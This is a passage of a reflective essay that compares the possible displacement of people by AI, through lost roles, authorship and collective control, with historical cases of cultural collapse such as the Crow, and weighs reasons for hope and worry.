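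One way to keep the concept of authorship is to change what it requires. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, argues that an author is the person who can answer for a work, even if other people or machines did much of it. He cites a trial in which 70 clinicians used AI for a second opinion. Their diagnostic accuracy rose from 75 to 82 per cent, and they remained responsible for the diagnoses. This idea is harder to apply to the Riemann proof. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it. Alpöge can vouch that a computer checked the proof, but mathematicians have usually expected more than that from someone who answers for a proof.

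Young people have the most to lose from displacement by AI. A prize-winning mathematician who never proves another theorem can still look back, as Plenty Coups did, on a career that made sense. A second-year doctoral student hasn't yet done anything that counts as an achievement by the old standards, and can't be sure what the new standards will be.

### Conquest or adoption by choice

People choose to use AI, and no soldiers are forcing them to. This differs from what the Crow faced, and it is mostly a reason for hope. There are no massacres to mourn, and people who dislike an AI tool can, at least for now, choose not to use it.

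But the people who choose a technology are often not the ones who lose by it. Yir Yoront women and young men were glad to have steel axes, and the older men had no say. The mathematicians didn't choose to have companies use their problems as benchmarks either. Refusing a technology also gets harder as others adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues think that parts of culture might become impossible to take part in without AI, much as it is hard to deal with a court without a lawyer.

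Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that people may not notice a loss of this kind. People know when they can't find work, but culture shapes what they want, so a culture that drifts away from what is good for them may feel like a change of taste. If so, people's contentment with AI would not show that they had lost nothing. The argument is hard to test because it is consistent with both contentment and complaint. Also, the first profession that AI overtook in public noticed the loss within days. Sahoo's worry seems more plausible for changes that no well-known event marks, such as a shift in whom people turn to for advice.

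The loss may also be harder to make sense of without an enemy. The Lakota know who took the Black Hills, and the idea of historical trauma helps some people because it places the blame outside themselves. If people chose each step toward their displacement by AI, they might have no one else to blame.

### Hunger, disease and possible plenty

Hunger explains most of the lost height on the Plains, and infection explains most of the lost births on Simbo. If AI brings plenty, those harms won't recur, and much of the evidence of the worst harms in the historical cases won't apply. The Cherokee payments suggest that money would also do some good directly, at least for the poorest children.

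This is a reason for hope, with two reservations. Plenty did not protect Greenlanders from suicide, which stayed common even as their health improved. People also might not share in the plenty. Kulveit and colleagues describe a worse scenario in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that food or housing becomes unaffordable in a booming economy. They compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. If that happened, the historical cases would be a closer guide to displacement by AI.

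Plenty also makes the historical cases weaker evidence. If hunger caused most of the harm, they don't show whether well-fed people will despair or be fine. The best evidence on that comes from small studies, such as one in which Rohingya refugees benefited from paid work but not from the same money without work.

### No other society to turn to

Every people that recovered had help from people outside it. The Hawaiians learned navigation from a Micronesian, and Māori took their claims to a tribunal that another people's parliament had set up. India gave the Tibetans land. Jews expelled from one country could usually settle in another, though with great hardship. If AI displaced all of humanity, there would be no other human society to shelter people, teach them what they had forgotten or be ashamed of how they were treated. This is a strong reason to be less hopeful, and we can't learn from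 the historical cases how a people would manage without outside help.

The unemployed suffer partly because they fall short of what their neighbours expect, and colonised peoples suffered partly from the contempt of settlers who thought themselves better. If AI meant that no human was needed, one consolation would be that nobody was less needed than anyone else. But displacement is unlikely to reach everyone at once, so the first to lose their roles would live for a time among people who still had theirs.

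Humanity is also building the other party, an advantage that no colonised people had. The Crow could not decide what the United States would value, but people can still influence what AI systems are like. A well-designed AI might respond to appeals that a nineteenth-century Congress ignored, though much depends on which people have that influence.

### Learning what the conqueror knows

Plenty Coups gave young Crow good advice when he told them to learn what the white man knew. A Crow child could learn law as well as any settler's child, and a Crow lawyer could win in court. The Point recommends following Plenty Coups's example and paying close attention to how AI is changing things.

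This advice is less useful against AI. A person takes twenty years to train, while a company can copy a trained model for the cost of running it. Lederman fears that AI's work will become as alien to us as ours is to a cockroach, in which case people could not take part as equals however much they studied. Even expecting to be overtaken may do harm. Kulveit and colleagues think firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, and the students in Ono's audience had good reason to wonder whether to finish their degrees.

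Plenty Coups's policy of education may still help people keep some control for longer, but it can't be expected to restore equality, which was its aim. People who understand AI are better able to regulate it and to notice when something has gone wrong, even if they can't do its work. AI can also teach much more patiently than the boarding schools did, and without forbidding pupils to speak their own language.

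### A rival made from human culture

The settlers who took Crow land knew almost nothing about counting coups, but language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing. The medallists also note that AI's mathematics builds on generations of human work. An AI civilisation might therefore keep much of what people value, including proofs, jokes and perhaps the names of every stretch of path above Val Camonica.

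Because AI has learned from human culture, there is some hope that much of that culture will survive, but less that people will live by it. The rabbis kept the rules of sacrifice alive by studying them every day, whereas a recording does not keep a dialect alive if nobody speaks it. The similarity between AI's work and people's may even make the loss worse. Nobody could mistake a settler's plough for a Crow achievement, but a machine's essay looks just like a person's, which is why the trouble with merit arises. Sahoo points out that a few languages and groups dominate the training data, so people from smaller cultures could find little of their own culture in what AI preserves.

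### One integrated life or many roles

Charles Taylor thought modern people have more roles to fall back on than the Crow did. The Point's editors accept that no modern society has anything like the Crow's single framework, but they think shared concepts such as merit are still vulnerable.

Having many roles protects people best when the roles are unlikely to be lost together. If someone has five roles, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of disappearing, the probability of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If a single cause determines whether all five disappear, the probability is 1 in 5. A mill closure takes away a person's job and perhaps their marriage, but AI could affect their roles as worker, teacher, friend and adviser at the same time. Kulveit et al. expect AI companions to serve as colleagues, therapists and romantic partners.

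I would not push this too far.

A child wants a parent's attention, not just competent care. Lederman doubts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that raising one's own children could become selfish if a robot that never lost its temper could do it instead, because a parent's small acts of care may matter more than doing them perfectly. Having many roles therefore protects people whose lives are full outside work, but it does much less for the professionals Lederman calls "workists", who have made a job the centre of who they are.

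### People who never steered history

Most people who ever lived had no influence on history, and many of them seem to have found their lives meaningful. Medieval peasants did not choose their king or their religion, and for centuries Jews in exile did not decide where they were allowed to live. If they could live well, losing collective control over the course of history may matter less than the people who now have the most control think.

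This is a good objection to the idea that people need to steer history, but it works less well against other parts of the loss. Peasants had lords who needed their harvest and children who needed their care. Exiled Jews ran their own schools and courts. Even people with no influence beyond their village had work that others depended on and customs that they kept up with their neighbours. Gradual disempowerment could remove that work and those customs as well.

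People may also care about belonging to something that shapes the future, even if they do little of the shaping. Lederman describes his own work as a small part of human thought, but he understands enough of the rest to feel part of a joint effort, and he expects to lose that feeling. It is hard to say how many people share it. Someone who sees history as God's work rather than ours, as most Jews before modern times did, might not miss it.

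### Who is being compared, and by whom

Indigenous peoples still exist, and some of their members object to being used as a warning to everyone else. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte has made this point about climate change. He argues that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia, while writers often describe ecological collapse as a horror still to come. It would be the same mistake to treat the Crow only as a warning to software engineers. The Point's editors come close to it when they say that the end of the Crow's culture can be viewed, if disputably, as part of the cost of progress, although Crow leaders were still awarding coups in this century.

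The objection affects how to learn from these peoples but doesn't rule it out. Their own accounts should count for more than a philosopher's reconstruction, and what they did afterwards should count as much as what they lost. A comparison that treats "them" as the past and "us" as the future is also wrong, because AI may displace these peoples too.

Margaret Wertheim (2026), in *Who says 'we' white man?*, asks whom AI companies mean when they promise to align AI with "our" values. Her example is American Samoa, where in November 2026 the US government auctioned exploration rights to 31 million acres of seabed, which holds minerals that technology companies want. The official in charge spoke of waters "we've stewarded", though Polynesians had lived there since prehistoric times and local opponents said the government had ignored calls for proper consultation. Her point also applies to talk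 of "humanity" losing its authorship. A loss of control by humanity as a whole would be new mainly to the people who now have a great deal of say over how AI develops, since others have never had much say over anything their governments did.

In *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias treat colonialism as more than an analogy for AI. They define colonialism as the seizure of assets around the world for an elite's benefit, together with a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. They see both in companies that train models on nearly everything artists and writers have made and that use large amounts of land and natural resources for their infrastructure. The historian Quinn Slobodian replies that this is ordinary capitalism and that colonialism should serve only as a loose metaphor for it. Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still orders the world, but they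 think its present form has colonial roots.

Slobodian seems right that the word can mislead, since having a novel copied into a training set is very different from losing a country. But Couldry and Mejias draw attention to the people behind AI, whom comparisons with the Crow tend to hide by putting AI itself in the settlers' place, as if it had arrived from elsewhere. At present, people run the companies and governments that build AI, and they can be voted out, taxed, sued or persuaded. The Crow sent delegation after delegation to Washington because people there were making the decisions about their land and might listen.
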